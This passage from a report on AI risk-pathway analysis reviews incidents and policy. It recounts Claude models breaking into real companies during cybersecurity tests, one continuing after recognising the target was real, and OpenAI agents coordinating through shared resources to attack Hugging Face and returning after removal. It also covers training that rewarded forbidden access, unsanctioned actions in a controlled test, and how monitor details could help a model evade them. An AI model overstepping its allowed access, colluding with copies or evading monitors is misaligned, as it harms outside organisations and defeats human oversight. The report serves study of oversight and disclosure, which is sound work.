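OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation.

In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, it had no internet access. It did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests.

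| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
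| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

These cases fit the badly isolated test much better than the Hugging Face attack does, because Claude used a connection that nobody had meant to leave open. The models used basic methods and no apparent stealth, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the activity.

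Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is convincing for the research model, which stopped once it understood what it was doing, but less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 kept going because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

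Google DeepMind's safety case treated a model's lack of situational awareness as a reason to think it was safe. In these runs, Claude caused harm largely because it misunderstood its situation, and in one case it stopped the attack because it came to understand its situation better. But Opus 4.7 recognised that a system was real and still carried on. Anthropic is rightly cautious about concluding that newer models behave better, since each model faced a different scenario.

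The harm was well short of severe, but isolation was again the safeguard that failed. Anthropic admits that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the runs live could have helped. Nobody noticed the earliest incidents, from April, until late July. By contrast, the public package registry automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour.

Both companies say that the safeguards on their public products would have blocked or flagged much of this behaviour. OpenAI tested part of this and found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for those products. The companies made these assessments themselves, after the incidents. If they are right, the same models were considerably more dangerous in internal tests than when customers used them.

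### Whether anyone had named these routes

Barrett and colleagues could not have copied the route from the 2026 incidents. Their review is dated 27 April 2026, eleven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had written a stray file to the shared service on 20 April but did not leave their first message until 12 May. Anthropic's earliest incidents may have happened before the review came out, but Anthropic did not find them until July.

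The reviewers could have known of similar incidents. The 44 that METR collected included agents breaking out of test environments, and METR took some of its cases from public documents. The review's list was also long enough that some real event was likely to match an entry. It has 14 entries, counting every version, scenario and outcome separately, plus four concerns that the reviewers only sketch. The reviewers also gave the badly isolated test the same rating as their two other examples of employee error, so they did not single it out as the one to expect.

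Several details would have been harder to get right by luck. The reviewers listed stealth as helpful but unnecessary for an escape from a test, and warned that staff might delay a shutdown because they weren't sure the incident was real. They also raised the possibility that many copies of a model could coordinate "through shared resources". They added that models might not yet be able to do this, but OpenAI's agents did so within weeks.

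The review's scenario was wrong in other ways. It has one agent, which steals from its own developer and sets itself up outside. The main victim was in fact an unrelated company, and the motive came from impossible tasks, neither of which was in the scenario.

Narrower lists covered the attack less well. It does not fit any of Google DeepMind's three kinds of sabotage, and none of Anthropic's nine pathways includes a model breaking into an unrelated organisation during a test. This doesn't refute Anthropic's list, which concerned routes to catastrophe.

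METR's May report came closer. METR had judged small rogue deployments plausible, and nobody had authorised the agents' joint project, although OpenAI had launched the agents itself. METR also expected an active investigation to expose any large deployment, and OpenAI blocked the tests and removed the agents' accounts within about a day of the 19 July alert. But the 5 July response had also looked successful, and new agents were out again by 8 July. METR's concept of robustness concerns whether a particular deployment survives, so it doesn't cover a problem that returns because later agents learn the same tricks or inherit what earlier ones left behind.

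This matching is vulnerable to hindsight, since anyone who knows what happened will find the relevant sentence in a long appendix. A fairer test would be to give people who had not heard of the incidents the list of routes and a mix of real and invented incidents, then see whether the real ones matched better. People can also name a route without expecting it to occur. One of the investigators wrote Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, despite presumably knowing METR's earlier findings well.

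### A controlled test

Incident reports rarely include a count of the times nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute reportedly obtained one in a controlled test of 122 runs, 10 of which contained a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. About 8% of runs therefore had at least one such action (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 15%, if the runs were independent).

The actions were also clustered. If the 19 actions had been spread at random across the 122 runs, about 18 runs would have had at least one. The actual number was smaller, which suggests that an agent that steps outside its instructions once is more likely to do so again, or that a few runs offered more opportunities.

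This is evidence that unsanctioned action is not confined to a single faulty test at OpenAI. But testers choose the task, tools and incentives, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. The 8% figure therefore cannot be used as the rate for ordinary internal work. An unsanctioned action also falls far short of severe harm.

### Finding the causes and revising the list

A root-cause investigation tries to establish what an agent did wrong and why. METR described how outsiders could do this in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published on 28 July, the day before its researchers first visited OpenAI.

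METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask how the agent reached its decisions, whether the agent deceived people or colluded with other copies of itself, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

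For that, investigators would need enough access to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough version would include retraining a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

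The investigation should cover training because the route to Hugging Face began before the July test. OpenAI's own inquiry found that training had rewarded models for accessing parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use, and that this became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. That model had also trained while the earlier message board was available.

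Aviation and healthcare have long recorded near-misses as well as accidents, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, and investigators use those records both to study single cases and to look for patterns. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to feed near-misses into a hazard log, a running record of hazards with their causes, consequences and severity. For the badly isolated test, the revision might look like this:

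| Part of the route | April 2026 | After the July disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | The test environment has unrestricted internet access | It may instead share a service that can reach the internet; some tasks may be impossible |
| Agents involved | One | Possibly hundreds, exchanging what they learn |
| Systems to check | Isolation, permissions, monitors | Also training rewards, leftover files and the authority to stop a test |
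| Who is harmed | Mainly the developer at first | Also unrelated organisations |
| Plausibility | Moderate without extra layers of defence | The escape has happened; severe harm still needs its own estimate |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. An incident makes the steps that occurred more plausible, but a reviewer should not automatically raise the plausibility of later steps by the same amount.

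### The limits OpenAI set

Wijk and colleagues got much less access than METR's proposal asks for. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises and later extended this to six. The researchers could study the agents' logs only while they were there.

OpenAI also decided what Wijk and colleagues could study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it officially began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the compromise of OpenAI's systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

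OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers write that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

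The researchers were also short of time. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI models to analyse much of them. Wijk called that analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed the models. Cotra said the team didn't learn how the agents had organised themselves until its last day there.

The evidence is therefore strongest on what the agents did during one week. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its explanation of how training produced the behaviour, which is what a reviewer would most need to judge whether the next model will do the same.

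### What a record of incidents leaves out

Anthropic's review found no severe harm in 141,006 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of severe harm would be about 1 in 47,000 per run. At that rate, a company would expect about 21 cases of severe harm in a million runs. The true rate may be far lower, but this record isn't enough to show that, and the runs were not independent because many shared the same scenarios and models. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are even weaker evidence about frequency. They were communicating with each other, so they count as closer to one event than to 700.

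Outsiders also see only the incidents that companies find and choose to report. Anthropic found its own because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. US congressman Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he could not be sure the OpenAI incident was unprecedented, because such reporting is voluntary.

Some routes may produce no recognisable incident until the damage is severe. OpenAI's agents crashed a service and broke into a company that noticed. There would be no such event to report if a model quietly weakened the software used to monitor its successors, or if a team slowly stopped understanding its own code.

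## What developers disclose and what reviewers may see

To find risk pathways that leave no incidents to study, reviewers have to know what the model can access and who checks its work. They also need the developer's own analysis to compare with their own list of pathways.

### What twelve safety frameworks contain

A developer's safety framework, the policy that explains how it will identify and control catastrophic risks, is the obvious place to look for its analysis. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted four areas equally: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

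A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the point, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results. The study gives the reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a company can dispute an individual score.

| | Overall | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
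| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 51% | 47% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion. It would score nearly three times the median, which suggests that many companies could improve by adopting practices already in use elsewhere.

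The criteria for risk modelling come closest to risk-pathway analysis. Meta scored 41% on them and xAI 31%, while the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. The study's examples from these two companies concern misuse, such as an automated attack on a company's network, so readers can learn little from them about how an internal coding agent might cause harm. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

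The companies scored even lower on finding risks they hadn't already named, with all twelve at 10% or less and most at 0%. A company that looks only for risks in fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks could easily miss the cloud outage.

These results show that outsiders can't find a company's routes to harm in its framework, but the company may still have a list of them. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so Anthropic got no credit for the nine sabotage pathways it had published in a separate report. The Anthropic framework they scored was its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

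A framework can also make a company look better than it is. The study notes that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company described a process, but could not check whether the process worked. A company could therefore score well on risk modelling with a list that leaves out the most dangerous route to harm.

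The rankings depend heavily on which documents count. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. This is another reason not to read much into small differences, though it doesn't show that they favoured G42.

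### A template for reports on internal use

Few frameworks describe internal use in enough detail for a reviewer. Delaney and colleagues' April 2026 guide proposes a standard risk report to fill this gap. The guide covers two threats: autonomous misbehaviour by a model, and insiders who misuse, steal or tamper with one. For each threat, the developer gives evidence under the headings of means, motive and opportunity, which METR used in its assessment of four companies.

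| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous misbehaviour | Tests of coding, AI research and covert reasoning | Behaviour when the model seems to be unwatched; past cheating | The model's permissions; monitoring; tests of the safeguards |
| Insider threats | How much more the model helps with harmful tasks than public models do | Staff vetting; past security violations | Who has access; logging; barriers to theft |

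Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken first, because models keep improving. Arguments about opportunity can last longer if people regularly try to break the safeguards. Eventually a model may have both the ability and the access to cause harm, and the safety case will then rest mostly on the model's motives. Delaney and colleagues want evidence about means, opportunity and motive so that one mistake doesn't undermine the whole case.

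They also ask developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out. Such an explanation would have helped readers tell whether Anthropic had a reason for dropping leaks from its list of pathways.

The developer would have 14 days to write a new report if an internal system was riskier than anything it had released publicly and its previous safety case no longer held. It would report every three months regardless. Outside reviewers would struggle to keep up, since a single round of comments took three months in the Gemini 2.5 Pro review.

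Developers would have to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems. This standard is reasonable when an employee who wants help with a weapon could get the same help from a public model. It is much less reassuring about sabotage, because a public model has no access to the company's training code. Stelling and colleagues also warn that standards could weaken across the industry if companies judge their risk by comparison with competitors.

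The guide lists three harmful outcomes: sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse and theft of model weights. Either threat can lead to any of them, which gives six broad combinations, but a developer could cover all six without tracing the steps from threat to outcome. A reviewer would still have to work out those steps, though the report would contain much of the information needed, such as the model's permissions.

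### What the law requires

Delaney and colleagues wrote the guide to suit California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. According to Delaney and colleagues, developers must send these summaries every three months or at another reasonable interval.

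New York's rules are almost the same. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to align the act with California's, and that they take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill behind them, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers' frameworks must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The frameworks must also explain how developers review their safeguards before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

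The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but not when it starts to use one internally. For a model used only internally, the main new information is the quarterly summary, which the developer sends to a state office in confidence. The bill exempts these summaries from public-records requests. The office may pass them to other government bodies, but an outside reviewer such as METR would probably have to ask the developer for them.

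According to Delaney and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks from developing and using the most powerful general-purpose models, but does not specify whether this covers internal use. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, defines "use" to include the developer's own use. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also guard against sabotage or escape by the models and explain in detail why any remaining risk is acceptable.

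Neither American law requires a list of risk pathways. The EU Code comes closer because it calls for scenarios for each systemic risk that signatories identify, but signatories write the scenarios themselves, so none of the three regimes requires an independent list. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped the third-party audit included in earlier drafts of New York's law. Developers in New York must report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a model, but that involvement could be minimal.

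Any list that a company based on New York's definition of catastrophic risk would also have gaps. The harm must reach the threshold for deaths, injuries or property damage, and it must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore excludes harm from a coding agent that chooses a bad setting while doing its assigned job.

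The rules on reporting incidents won't reveal many near-misses either. In New York, three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to use deception against its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so a similar event would be reportable only as the fourth kind, and lawyers could dispute whether it qualified. California's legislators similarly amended their bill to limit some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

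### What reviewers ask for

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* ends with a long list of materials that Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply. The table covers four that are especially useful for analysing risk pathways, and its last column applies each one to the cloud outage.

| Material | What it should cover | What a reviewer could learn about the outage |
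|---|---|---|
| System model | The model, tools, memory and monitors; the teams that use them; permissions and oversight | Whether an agent can change capacity settings on live services |
| Hazard log | Known hazards, their causes, consequences and severity | Whether the company has recorded bad settings as a hazard |
| The developer's pathway analysis | Precursor and direct routes, including those that need none of the tested abilities | Whether the company has considered this route |
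| Conditions under which the case lapses | Model updates, jumps in ability and wider use, with ways to detect them | Whether giving agents more access would trigger a new assessment |

They also want the developer to set a maximum tolerable probability of harm, estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, and identify the weakest parts of its argument. Identifying those weak points would take the developer very little effort and save reviewers a lot of time.

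The reviewers' request for an argument that the hazard log is complete is harder to meet, because no developer can prove that its log is complete. A description of how the developer searched for hazards would be a realistic substitute.

In the most thorough review, outsiders would run tests themselves, read records of what agents did, watch the monitors at work, and see how results change under different conditions. If a developer can't allow this, Barrett and colleagues ask for at least diagrams, sample logs, monitor outputs, examples of failures or near-misses, and evidence that the safeguards were actually in use. That evidence can change a conclusion, because a monitor that covers a tenth of an agent's sessions supports a much weaker argument than one that covers them all, even if the written policy is worded the same.

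Charnock and colleagues suggest some more specific questions for developers: what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, how long agents usually run without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and whether staff have tried to make a model fool the monitors consistently. The answers would help a reviewer estimate how likely an error is to pass through several steps of a route before anyone notices.

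### Why developers hold information back

Developers have several reasons to keep such details private, and Charnock and colleagues take most of them seriously. One is to protect trade secrets. If a company reveals how much computing power it devotes to internal models, competitors may learn its strategy or discover that it has begun training a new model. They may also respond by automating their own research faster, which would increase the risk that disclosure was meant to reduce.

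Security is a stronger reason to withhold information. A description of a company's monitors could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that reads it, avoid them. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to consider the risk from misaligned models when deciding what to redact. They also want the report's section on insider threats to go to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of staff vetting and access rules could help an employee who plans to misuse a model. Companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems, for security reasons too.

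Companies may also worry about embarrassment. A developer that admits its agents work for days with little human review may attract criticism or a regulator's attention. Charnock and colleagues accept that no method of disclosure entirely removes this problem. But embarrassment is a poor reason to keep information from a reviewer, because the embarrassing fact may be what makes a risk pathway plausible.

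The usual answer is controlled access, in which the developer publishes a summary and shows the sensitive details to a regulator or to a trusted outsider who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The developer can also delay publishing a detail until it loses its commercial value. Barrett and colleagues add that a developer who withholds confidential evidence should acknowledge that it exists and explain its role in the argument. Readers could then see which conclusions depend on material that only a few people have checked.

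Companies already have to solve a similar problem for internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to limit the risk: different levels of access for different auditors, a "clean room" for examining material under controlled conditions, and limits on how long or how fast auditors can view it.

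They also distinguish logs and source code, which allow the best checks but create the greatest security risk, from staff interviews, incident records and descriptions of safeguards, which are less sensitive. The less sensitive sources could be a good place to start a risk-pathway analysis, because an engineer doesn't have to show anyone the code to explain that people routinely approve changes they haven't read.

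### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within a company with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this arrangement in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October. METR and Redwood Research have also taken part in a pilot at OpenAI.

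Embedded evaluators could observe things that rarely appear in documents, such as how often warnings arrive too late or whether exceptions to the access rules are accumulating. They could also follow up an incomplete answer the same day. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may start to share the staff's assumptions, including about which routes aren't worth considering. Gomez and colleagues identify a similar trade-off for audits. In-house teams reduce the exposure of sensitive information, but their independence is more questionable than an outside firm's.

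Who should pay evaluators is still an open question. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves the work dependent on other funders, who may not be able to support continuous reviews at every large developer. Direct payment from companies would bring in more money, but evaluators who depended on the next contract might soften unwelcome findings. New York offers a possible model. MultiState reports that large developers there will pay fees to fund state oversight, and a similar fee could fund embedded evaluators without letting each company choose its own.

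Publication is even more contentious. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. The openness Cotra wants so far depends largely on each company's consent, as it did when Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment.

When a developer redacts a safety document that New York law requires it to publish, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The rule doesn't cover reports by outsiders, but a company and an evaluator could write the same terms into their agreement.

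They could also agree in advance that the evaluator may publish its list of risk pathways. Each entry would name the cause, the type of safeguard that might fail and the resulting harm, but leave out monitor settings and network details that would help an attacker. Other researchers could then look for missing pathways without seeing the confidential evidence about the listed ones.
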